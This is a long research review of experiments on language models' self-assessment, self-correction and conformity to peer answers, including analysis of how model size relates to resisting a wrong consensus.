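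Another test lets the model withdraw its answer or bet on it. A model with good self-assessment withdraws wrong answers far more often than right ones and bets more on the right ones. The best bet also depends on the payoffs. Suppose a model can stake between 1 and 10 points and wins or loses whatever it staked. If its chance of being right is p, a stake of w earns w(2p − 1) on average. It should stake 10 points whenever p is above 50%, so a model that always stakes the maximum may still be able to distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

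In a delegation test, the model can hand a question to a teammate. Suppose each would get 60 of 100 questions right alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the model hands over the 40 questions it would get wrong, the teammate gets 24 of them right and the team scores 84. If it hands over 40 at random, the team scores 60, the same as either alone.

In the last test, the experimenter tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and lets it try again. The model does well if it gives a different answer, which requires it to predict what it would otherwise have said.

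A high rate of revision or withdrawal is not good in itself in any of these tests. For example, a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right might change 40 answers after a review, correcting 20 wrong answers and replacing 20 right ones with wrong ones. It would have corrected two thirds of its original errors but would still have 70 right answers.

In general, the change in accuracy is

gain = (1 − a) × f − a × s

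where a is the accuracy before the review, f is the share of wrong answers the model fixes, and s is the share of right answers it spoils. At 70% accuracy, fixing two thirds of the errors makes up for spoiling 29% of the right answers. At 95% accuracy, it makes up for spoiling only 3.5%. Since larger models are usually more accurate, they have to be more selective than small ones just to break even.

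### Self-correction since 2023

Early studies reported that models could improve their answers by criticising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that much of this improvement came from how the studies were set up. In their own tests, they had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again with the review available. They repeated the review once and gave the model no outside feedback.

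| Model | School maths, before | After two reviews | Common sense, before | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

Accuracy fell in every case. The small drops could be due to chance, because all the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, but the large drops are far too big for that. The prompt's wording also affected the size of the drop. Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics fell by 4 points after the first review when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain, compared with 18.5 points under the default prompt.

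Some earlier studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model reviewed only wrong answers and could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. In another study, the first prompt had left out instructions that the review prompt contained. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt of a writing task, the initial score was 81.8%, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%. One round of review also takes three model calls. With the same number of calls, an older version of GPT-3.5 could answer a mathematics question three times and take a majority vote, which raised its accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

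The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers successfully corrected them on general tasks. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training, or on tasks unusually suited to it.

Newer models do better at reconsidering their answers, especially when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on seven sets of tasks. In one set, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard but easy to check. Reviewing its answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

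The gains were smaller on a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning problems. The shares in this table come from the counts of wrong answers corrected and correct answers made wrong.

| Model | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.8% | 12% | 35% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 11% | 8% | 42.8% |
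| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 27% | 23% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |

Haiku is close to the hypothetical model that changes many answers and gains nothing. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about a point, and Stav and colleagues suggest that stronger models may get diminishing returns from review. But Gemini 3 Pro was good at selecting which answers to change. If it had changed right answers to wrong ones at Flash Lite's rate, its accuracy would have dropped by more than 15 points.

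That selectivity did not extend to every task. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. The study also can't isolate the effect of size, because the five models come from four developers and the two Gemini tiers come from different releases.

Reasoning models complicate the test because they have often checked their work already. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that asking such a model to review its answer measures only what revision adds after that first round of thinking. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that this extra revision adds little. In *RefineBench* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did a lot of checking in its first reply and much less when asked to refine it.

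A second review can also undo improvements from the first. *SciΠvot* (2026) tested recent models on judgements that arise midway through research projects, and asked them to reconsider twice without feedback. One model, Terra, scored 29.2% initially, 52.0% after the first review and 42.7% after the second. In one case, Claude Opus chose the wrong plan, switched to the right one after questioning how the project scored its results, then switched back because of a premise that the project's code contradicted.

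Some apparent self-correction is only better formatting. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), asking a large model called Hy3 to review its answers seemed to raise its score on a general-knowledge test by 27.5 points. But many of its first replies had no answer that the marking program could read, probably because the model ran out of space. Where the program could read both replies, Hy3 had not changed any answers. Any comparison of model sizes has to rule out this effect, because models differ in how long their replies are.

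### Three ways a review can fail

A model may fail to notice an error, notice it without acting on it, or act on an answer that was right.

Models can fail to notice flaws in their own reasoning. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B correctly judged 44.1% of another model's flawed arguments but only 17.3% of its own. Its own flawed arguments came from puzzles it had already got wrong, so part of the difference may be that those puzzles are harder for it.

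Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, avoided this problem by using identical errors. Tsui inserted an error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the proportion by which its correction rate falls when errors are in its own reply rather than in a user's message. A fall from 80% to 20%, for example, gives a blind spot of 0.75. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. These models could correct the errors but mostly didn't when the errors were in their own text. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. But every reply in this test contained an error, so the result doesn't show how many right answers "Wait"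 would turn into wrong ones.

The blind spot for inserted errors is also weak evidence of how often models in ordinary use miss errors they could correct. When Tsui presented models' own errors to them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can therefore correct an error without detecting it, by solving the problem again. A high detection rate can also be misleading, because a model that calls every answer wrong detects all its errors.

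This failure is hard to distinguish from the previous one when a model repeats its answer. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, found that of the wrong answers that stayed wrong after a review, 56.1% were simple repetitions and 28.1% were different wrong answers.

In the same test, reviews by five models without extended reasoning improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. In 69.6% of those 342 cases, the model had found a nonexistent fault in a correct answer. The reviews did the most damage on easy questions, where more of the original answers were correct.

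*Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested whether a single tendency to change answers explains both why models correct wrong answers and why they abandon right ones, and found that this depends on how much a model can write before it settles on an answer. The study trained a simple classifier on a model's internal values to predict which wrong answers it would correct, then tested whether the classifier also predicted which right answers it would abandon. For Qwen3-4B, it did to some extent when replies were limited to 96 tokens, even after accounting for the model's confidence. With 1,024 tokens, the classifier no longer added to what confidence predicted. A model with room to reason can therefore correct and abandon answers for different reasons, which makes it more plausible to reduce the errors it introduces without losing the corrections.

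### Delegating a question or trying again

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) built two games that do not ask models to report their confidence. In the Delegate Game, the model first sees a record of earlier questions that shows how often its teammate was right. It then decides whether to answer each new question or delegate it, aiming to get as many right as possible for the team. Ackerman compared these decisions with how the model had done on the same questions in a separate test.

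A model could do fairly well at this by delegating questions that look hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and rated difficulty. Many of the 17 models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the correlation was never above 0.3. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on a set of science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual ones.

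The models scored poorly for several reasons. Some rarely delegated, even when the teammate had a perfect record. Others relied on misleading cues, for example by delegating questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at those. When the models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given in the separate test, so an earlier correct answer did not guarantee another.

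The project's interim report, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, covered 11 models and separated these effects. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. A model can have useful information about its own errors and still lose points by delegating too often or too rarely.

In the Second Chance Game, the model gets the kind of second try described above. Answers can change just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman ran a version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". The score is

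lift = (change rate when told it was wrong − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after being told it was wrong, its lift is 30/80, or 0.375. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Picking one of the four options at random would have changed 75% of the answers, more than any model changed.

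Ackerman reports that newer and larger models did better in both games, but the study does not separate size from date or training. Some of its results also count against a simple effect of size. How strongly models responded to the teammate's ability did not correlate with their own size or performance. In the Second Chance Game, only the changes made by GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the small model GPT-4o Mini passed every check against alternative explanations on both sets of questions. All three are OpenAI models, which suggests that something in OpenAI's training was responsible. In the interim report, GPT-4.1 was worse than the older GPT-4o at judging when to delegate.

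### Withdrawing, betting and asking for help

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, described earlier for its withdrawal score, has 524 questions in six areas. In five of those areas, the model also bets on each answer or declines to bet. The clearest failure was on six trick questions, where 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, kept them all and bet on them all.

In the sixth area, the model chooses how to respond before answering. It can answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of these questions directly, even though it had the best withdrawal score of any model. Cacioli takes this to mean that Sonnet monitors its answers without regulating its approach. But a hint earns at most half credit, so answering directly is the best choice whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.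 Sonnet scored 0.910 out of 1, which implies it was usually right. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for more hints and scored 0.803.

The battery's results on model size differ across three model families. On its confidence task, the withdrawal score rose from 17.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano to 22.4 for mini and 27.7 for the full model. In the Gemma models, it was 18.3 points at both 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and 16.7 at 27 billion. It fell with size in the Qwen series, but the largest Qwen model was the specialised programming model. The Gemma comparison is the most informative, because OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models. Each model answered the task's 90 questions only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The correlation between the accuracy and withdrawal rankings was 0.16, so they were close to unrelated, although Cacioli describes them as largely inverted.

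Petrova, Burden and Wynne's *MetaLoop* tested 12 leading models and 460 people on seven tasks covering measuring one's own uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. Most models produced usable signals of confidence but failed to act on them appropriately, and only one combined good calibration with rational bets. People also showed gaps between monitoring their uncertainty and acting on it, but they tended to avoid losses, while the models were overconfident. Accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability, and highly accurate models often approved their own errors. The published summary does not compare models by size, and accuracy is only a loose stand-in for size.

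In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested whether models act on information about their own weaknesses. Wang measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight subject areas and labelled an area as weak for a model if it scored below its own median there. The models then worked on two-part tasks, with each part drawing on a different area. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-area parts that a model answered on its own and got wrong.

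| What the model received | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information | 60.0% |
| Its own scores by area | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction on how to use them | 51.4% |
| An outside program that decided when to hand over | 14.3% |

Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control and not monitoring. The first two rows do show that the scores alone changed nothing. But the drop in the last row is partly due to the definition of failure, which excludes any part the program hands over. When Wang counted the answers of a helper who was right about half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a real but much smaller improvement. The main measure of self-knowledge in *MIRROR* is also weak. It is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers freely, which reflects the effect of the format more than the model's ability to judge its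 own answers.

Wang also concludes that scale does not solve the problem, based mainly on three Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, whose confident failure rates were 78.7%, 55.0% and 61.3%. Wang reports in an appendix that their accuracy rose with size, but in the main results it was 38.8%, 41.4% and 39.2%. When Wang repeated 100 of the tasks with more randomness in the models' word choice, the confident failure rate fell to 39.0% for the smallest model and 27.0% for the middle one. The 70-billion model did better than the 8-billion one both times, but changing the settings and tasks affected the rate more than changing the model size.

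### Revision in smaller and larger models

The most direct evidence on size comes from tests that challenge a model's answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested five Qwen and three Llama models this way. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, abandoned 17.9% of its right answers and corrected 3.6% of its wrong ones, a ratio of 5. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model corrected 22.9% of its wrong answers, and its ratio was 0.7. The share of right answers abandoned differed by only about 2 percentage points between the smallest and largest Qwen models, so nearly all the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers. The ratio also fell steadily with size in the Llama models.

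Even with the largest model's ratio, such challenges can still lower accuracy, because the ratio compares two rates and does not account for an accurate model having more right answers to lose. By the formula for the gain, a model with a ratio of 0.7 loses accuracy if it was right more than 59% of the time before the challenge. A challenge also hints that the answer is wrong, so the test does not measure self-revision alone.

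Larger models also recover better from errors placed in their reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), such errors reduced success by an average of 78.1% in models below 30 billion parameters and 41.7% in larger ones, excluding DeepSeek-R1, which recovered much better than the rest. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that size helped clearly on harder tasks but much less on simple ones.

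Some evidence points in the other direction. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a DeepSeek model had the highest accuracy, 94%, but fixed the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. It may not be worse at correcting itself, because a model that gets nearly everything right the first time is left with the errors that are hardest to fix.

In Tsui's results on school mathematics, a small model with extra training on reasoning had a far smaller blind spot than an ordinary model almost nine times its size. The blind spot was 0.971 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.689 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. It was 0.134 for a version of the 8-billion model that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 examples of reasoning, many of which include corrections.

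## Building a fair test of peer influence

A model that reconsiders an answer alone has no new evidence, but peers' answers can be evidence. A model that changes its answer after seeing them may therefore be right or wrong to do so, and a fair test has to distinguish the two cases.

### When following the group is rational

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a model is 80% sure of A. Five peers, each right 70% of the time, all answer B. Each peer is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to answer B when B is right as when it is wrong. If their errors are independent, these factors multiply:

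Most real groups fall between having fully independent errors and being copies of one another. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source should count as when each is right 65% of the time. They count as three if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are copies.

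Shao and colleagues then gave reports like these to four recent models, in prompts that stated how reliable and how closely related the reports were. When the reports were independent, the probabilities from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. Telling these two models to count each source only once made their probabilities less accurate, because both followed the instruction and discarded real evidence. The same instruction made the small Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent but more accurate when they were copies, which suggests that Haiku had been counting copies as separate evidence.

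So some current models can weigh a group correctly when given figures for how reliable and independent its members are. Most conformity experiments leave the model to guess. If the peers are language models, they are unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of them. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so on 99.87%. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so a group of strong models may provide less independent evidence than its size suggests.

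### Recording a private answer

The test starts with the question alone, with no peers in sight. The experimenter records the model's answer and, ideally, its confidence.

Collecting one answer per question takes few trials, but if the model picks its words with some randomness, its next answer may differ for reasons unrelated to peers. Experimenters can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Any change in the answer then comes from the prompt, although users of the model may see more varied behaviour. Experimenters can also ask each question many times to measure how far the whole distribution of answers moves. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did this, and needed almost 198,000 trials to cover ten sentences and six models.

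### Choosing which questions count

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test modelled on Asch's experiment. The test kept only the factual questions that a model had first answered correctly. The prompt then presented the model as the last participant in a group, after up to nine others had given the same wrong answer. All the models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, conformed to some degree, and they did so more often on questions where their initial confidence was low. This is consistent with the odds calculation, under which a less certain model should need less evidence to change its answer.

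A right answer may still be a guess. If a model either knows the answer to a four-option question or picks at random, its wrong answers are three quarters of its guesses, and the share of its right answers that are lucky is

lucky share = (1 − a) / 3a

where a is its accuracy. The 23 open models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* averaged 36.9% on a set of hard science questions, so up to 57% of their right answers there may have been luck. On a general-knowledge test, the figure was about 12%.

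The same study tried to exclude guesses by keeping only the answers that a model didn't change after seeing one wrong peer. On the science questions, four wrong peers overturned 34.4% of these answers and 84.0% of the others. But this filter also removes answers that a model knew and gave up easily, so it makes the models look more resistant to peers than they are. Asking each question several times without peers, and keeping the answers that stay the same, would avoid this problem but require more calls to the model.

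Selecting questions separately for each model also makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. A larger model usually answers more questions correctly, so its set includes harder ones, on which it may be less sure and yield more often. Using only the questions that every model got right gives them all the same set, but leaves mostly easy questions.

### Showing the peers' answers

Most experimenters write the peers' answers themselves, which lets them show every model the same group and decide whether that group is right. But scripted peers can't react to the model, and some effects appear only when they do. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, let groups of models revise their answers after seeing one another's. On a set of questions built around misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus at least 71% of the time, compared with at most 32% for groups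 that started mostly wrong. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that models in live discussions moved towards their peers' current choices more strongly than people did. Experimenters have less control with live peers, because each model under test may face a different group with different errors.

Peers can give bare answers, which isolate the effect of agreement, or argue for them. Arguments are closer to how models work together, but they also test whether the model can spot flawed reasoning. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, four peers with the same wrong bare answer overturned 22.8% of right answers to general knowledge questions. A one-line reason raised this to 24.9%. Expressions of certainty lowered it to 18.6%, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that a confident tone consistently increased conformity.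 The two studies used different models and wordings, so neither result on tone is safe to generalise.

Other details of the script also affect conformity. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a wrong answer more often if they already find it plausible, so the test is milder when peers push a random wrong option. Soffer and colleagues found that labels giving the peers a group identity can raise or lower conformity. The KAIROS benchmark also varies the peers' track record.

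The experimenter also has to decide whether the peers should always be wrong. Using only wrong peers halves the number of trials, but it can't distinguish a stubborn model from one that rejects only wrong answers. A test with both right and wrong peers, such as the earlier benchmark BenchForm, needs three measures. The conformity rate is the share of trials in which the model drops its private answer for the peers' answer. The other two are the rate of harmful revision among answers that were right at first and the rate of beneficial revision among those that were wrong at first.

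Studies differ in which trials they include in the conformity rate. Neither revision rate counts changes from one wrong answer to another, although these can also be conformity.

### Asking again

When an experimenter repeats a question, whether the model can still see its earlier answer can affect how often it changes that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then read advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. When the model could see its earlier answer, it never changed it without advice and changed it 39.2% of the time after opposing advice. When the experimenters replaced the earlier answer with "xx", the model changed its answer 85.0%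 of the time after opposing advice.

Deutsch and Gerard's students also yielded less after writing their answers down. Letting a model see its earlier answer is realistic, since models in a conversation can normally see what they wrote. Hiding the answer shows more clearly how much weight the model gives its peers. Rates from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

Stating the adviser's accuracy also gives each trial a correct size of adjustment. On a two-option question, if a model has confidence c in its answer and one adviser with accuracy r disagrees, its confidence should become

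c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

With c at 80% and r at 70%, this is 63%, so the model should be less sure but keep its answer. When its answer was hidden, Gemma's adjustments to opposing advice averaged 2.58 times the correct size. An adjustment that large would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Its adjustments to supporting advice were nearly right, at 1.10 times the correct size. Even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which makes the advice worthless, the model switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%.

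This comes closer than a conformity rate to measuring good judgement. The drawback is that real peers rarely come with a known accuracy.

### Choosing a control condition

Models change some answers simply because they see a question twice. A fair test therefore needs a second round without the peers, and the conclusion depends on what replaces them. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) compared several versions of the second round on six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts that pushed a wrong answer did so in six lines.

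| Added before the second answer | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from six named people, in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The wrong answer had a larger effect with no speaker than when six numbered people gave it, although the six people seem to have a large social effect when compared with the request to double-check. Hu and Qu conclude that models mostly respond to the repeated answer as if it were evidence, and that only the increase above 66.5% should count as an effect of the source.

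A model might read an unattributed line in a prompt as coming from the user. Placing the wrong answer in a corrupted log file, which has no speaker, had almost the same effect, at 67.7%. In a separate test on two of the models, describing the lines as an unrelated random string reduced the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%. These results support the evidence explanation, though the lines still had a large effect when described as random.

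When the six unattributed lines in the prompt repeated the right answer, models that had already given it still switched to a wrong one 25.7% of the time. A test that counts every switch from a right answer to a wrong one as conformity will therefore overstate conformity. Soffer and colleagues avoid this by counting only switches to the wrong answer that the peers gave.

### Misleading a model and correcting it

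In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) applied this procedure in both directions. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, covering logic puzzles, science, general academic knowledge and common misconceptions. Each model answered alone and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It then saw short remarks from six scripted peers with ordinary first names and answered again, with its first answer still in view.

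In the control condition, three of the six peers gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. In the other conditions, all six agreed on either the right answer or one randomly chosen wrong answer.

| Model | Harmful revision, divided peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, divided peers | Beneficial revision, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
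| Mistral (7 billion) | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47.3 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it. They caution that harmful revision is measured on questions the model first got right and beneficial revision on questions it first got wrong, which are probably harder. Peers who give no reasons may not help much with harder questions. But a model should also be less sure of its answers to them, which ought to make it easier to correct.

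The choice of control matters at least as much. In the divided group, the right answer had three votes and no wrong answer had more than one, so this group already pushed models towards the right answer. That left less room for unanimous right peers to improve on it. Qwen, for instance, corrected 55.6% of its errors with divided peers, so it could have gained at most 44.4 percentage points with unanimous ones.

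Hu and Qu's later experiment used the same pool of questions, the same four models and two smaller ones, and added a plain request to double-check. Compared with that request, six numbered people raised harmful revision by 47.1 points and beneficial revision by 47.9, so the asymmetry disappeared. The experiments differ in other ways, including how they chose the wrong answer, but the claim that models are easier to mislead clearly depends on the baseline. The claim also doesn't hold for Mistral, whose beneficial revision rose more than its harmful revision.

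In another condition, all six peers said they were unsure, and 25.3% of answers still changed, not far below the 33.9% that changed with the divided group. Llama changed 44.0% of its answers when no peer offered an answer and 39.4% when all six did. Randomness is an unlikely explanation, because the models normally chose the most probable token. Six expressions of doubt may themselves be a social cue, as average confidence fell by 2.93 points on the 10-point scale. This condition shows how unstable some models' answers are, but it can't replace a control without peers.

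Models' stated confidence also fell slightly after they followed a unanimous group, by an average of 0.46 points when they abandoned a right answer and 0.45 when they corrected a wrong one. With divided peers, the average drops were 0.39 and 0.22. But in Hu and Qu's experiment, models that had abandoned a right answer assigned the wrong one an average token probability of 0.92. A small drop in stated confidence would be a poor warning that a model had been misled.

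Qu and colleagues also tested two common remedies: asking the model to reason step by step in both rounds, and adding a third round in which it reflected on the conversation. These figures combine trials in which one peer had a job title, such as research director, with trials in which the title was left out.

| Prompt | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, all peers right |
|---|---|---|
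| Standard | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection afterwards | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Both remedies protected right answers but also prevented corrections of wrong ones. The result for step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret because reasoning can also change a model's first answers. The questions the model still gets wrong after reasoning may be harder, or the model may have written a convincing argument for the wrong option. Reflection undid 41.1% of the harmful revisions caused by unanimous wrong peers and 27.7% of the beneficial ones caused by unanimous right peers. That difference is too small to make reflection a reliable filter for harmful revisions.

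Hu explains that a good filter is hard to build because a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. To block harmful revisions and allow beneficial ones, a system has to identify the original answers that were right, which is the self-assessment problem again. Across six model families, the best signals Hu found for this had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.89. In the Qwen2.5 series, the smallest model was close to chance, but there was no clear improvement between 7 and 72 billion parameters. A classifier given the model's written reasons for changing its answer did no better than chance, at 0.46.

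This limit applies to filters that use only information the model already has. A calculator, a retrieved document or a fresh derivation can add evidence about the answer. Information about the peers, such as the fact that all five read the same web page, can also add evidence.

### Separating pressure from evidence

A model that follows its peers on a question with a right answer may be treating their answers as evidence or responding to something like social pressure. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations with a choice that had no right answer. The model played one of 20 people in a meeting, voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt told the model that it privately preferred one fruit and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. The conformity rate was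 the share of votes for the colleagues' choice, averaged over both fruits.

One sentence in the prompt made the ballot either secret or public. The colleagues' opinions were the same in both cases, so Bito et al. attribute any increase in agreement under the public ballot to normative conformity. To test informational conformity, they varied whether the colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting.

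Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 did so only when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review or that the colleagues would keep working together. Five models, including GPT-5.1, conformed more when the colleagues had seen the room. Three models were also influenced by an irrelevant detail, shirt colour. They were more likely to follow a stranger wearing the same colour shirt as a colleague whose proposals had won support in earlier meetings.

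The experiment shows that publicity changes votes even when it adds no information about the fruit, but it doesn't establish why. A model may be predicting how an employee in such a meeting would vote. The prompt also supplied the preference, so a model that changed its vote was not giving up its own judgement. Each condition had 120 repetitions, but most of the models ran with little or no randomness, so the repetitions provide much less evidence than 120 different questions would.

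Bito et al. also looked for a difference inside the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the model's earlier layers, the sentence about the public ballot and the sentence about the colleagues' knowledge changed its internal values in different directions. That could reflect two mechanisms of conformity, but any two sentences with different meanings might produce such a difference.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the study followed the group in every public vote with four colleagues. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not respond to publicity, the performance review or the prospect of working together again, but it also ignored colleagues who had seen the room when it had not. A test of social pressure alone would have made it look independent.

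## Whether larger models resist a wrong consensus better

Larger models usually keep a right answer more often than smaller ones when the rest of the group is wrong, but their advantage shrinks on questions they find hard. Bito and colleagues' experiment did not test this, because its vote had no right answer. In live discussions where each model holds part of the evidence, size helps in some model families but not in others. More capable models follow a majority more closely when the choice is arbitrary.

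### Twelve open models against seven wrong peers

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly alone. The model then saw wrong answers from seven peers, without reasons, but could not see its own earlier answer.

Model size strongly predicted solvability, with a rank correlation of 0.949, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the models were identical. Larger models also tended to conform less, but this correlation was much weaker, at −0.466, and not statistically significant. With only 12 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test. The 95% confidence interval for the conformity correlation runs from −0.820 to 0.147, so the data are compatible with both a strong benefit from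 size and no benefit.

Without step-by-step reasoning, average conformity fell with model size, from 27.8% for the two models with up to 4 billion parameters to 10.4% for the six with 7 to 14 billion and 7.1% for the four with 27 billion or more. But much of the first figure is due to one model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which conformed in 40.8% of trials across the nine tasks. No other model exceeded 16.9%. The medium and large models differ by only about 3 percentage points.

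In 34 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the large models conformed in at most 20% of trials. But the largest of them, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, conformed in 32% to 40% of trials on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with up to ten options. Soffer and colleagues cite a similar result from Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), whose *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* tested models that process images as well as text. Difficulty had a much stronger effect than size. The larger models conformed less than the small ones on simple tasks but were just as vulnerable at the limit of their abilities.

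This pattern fits the odds calculation for weighing peers, in which the evidence needed to change an answer depends on the model's confidence, not its size. Developers often pay for a larger model because their questions are hard, but on those questions it may resist a wrong consensus no better than a smaller one.

### Whether accuracy explains the advantage

Soffer and colleagues conclude that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the tasks. Part of their evidence fits this explanation well. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other 11 models found hardest, with an average rank correlation of 0.482, so difficulty helps to explain which tasks a model conforms on.

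It is less clear that solvability explains which models conform. If size affects conformity only by way of solvability, the correlation between size and conformity should be roughly the product of two others, size with solvability (0.949) and solvability with conformity (−0.448):

0.949 × (−0.448) = −0.425

The observed correlation between size and conformity, −0.466, is close to what we would expect if solvability affected conformity and size were only a marker of solvability. But the data fit the opposite explanation just as well, in which size affects conformity and solvability is only a marker of size. That explanation predicts a correlation between solvability and conformity of 0.949 × (−0.466), or −0.442, and the observed one is −0.448. Size and solvability rank these 12 models so similarly that the data can't distinguish the two explanations.

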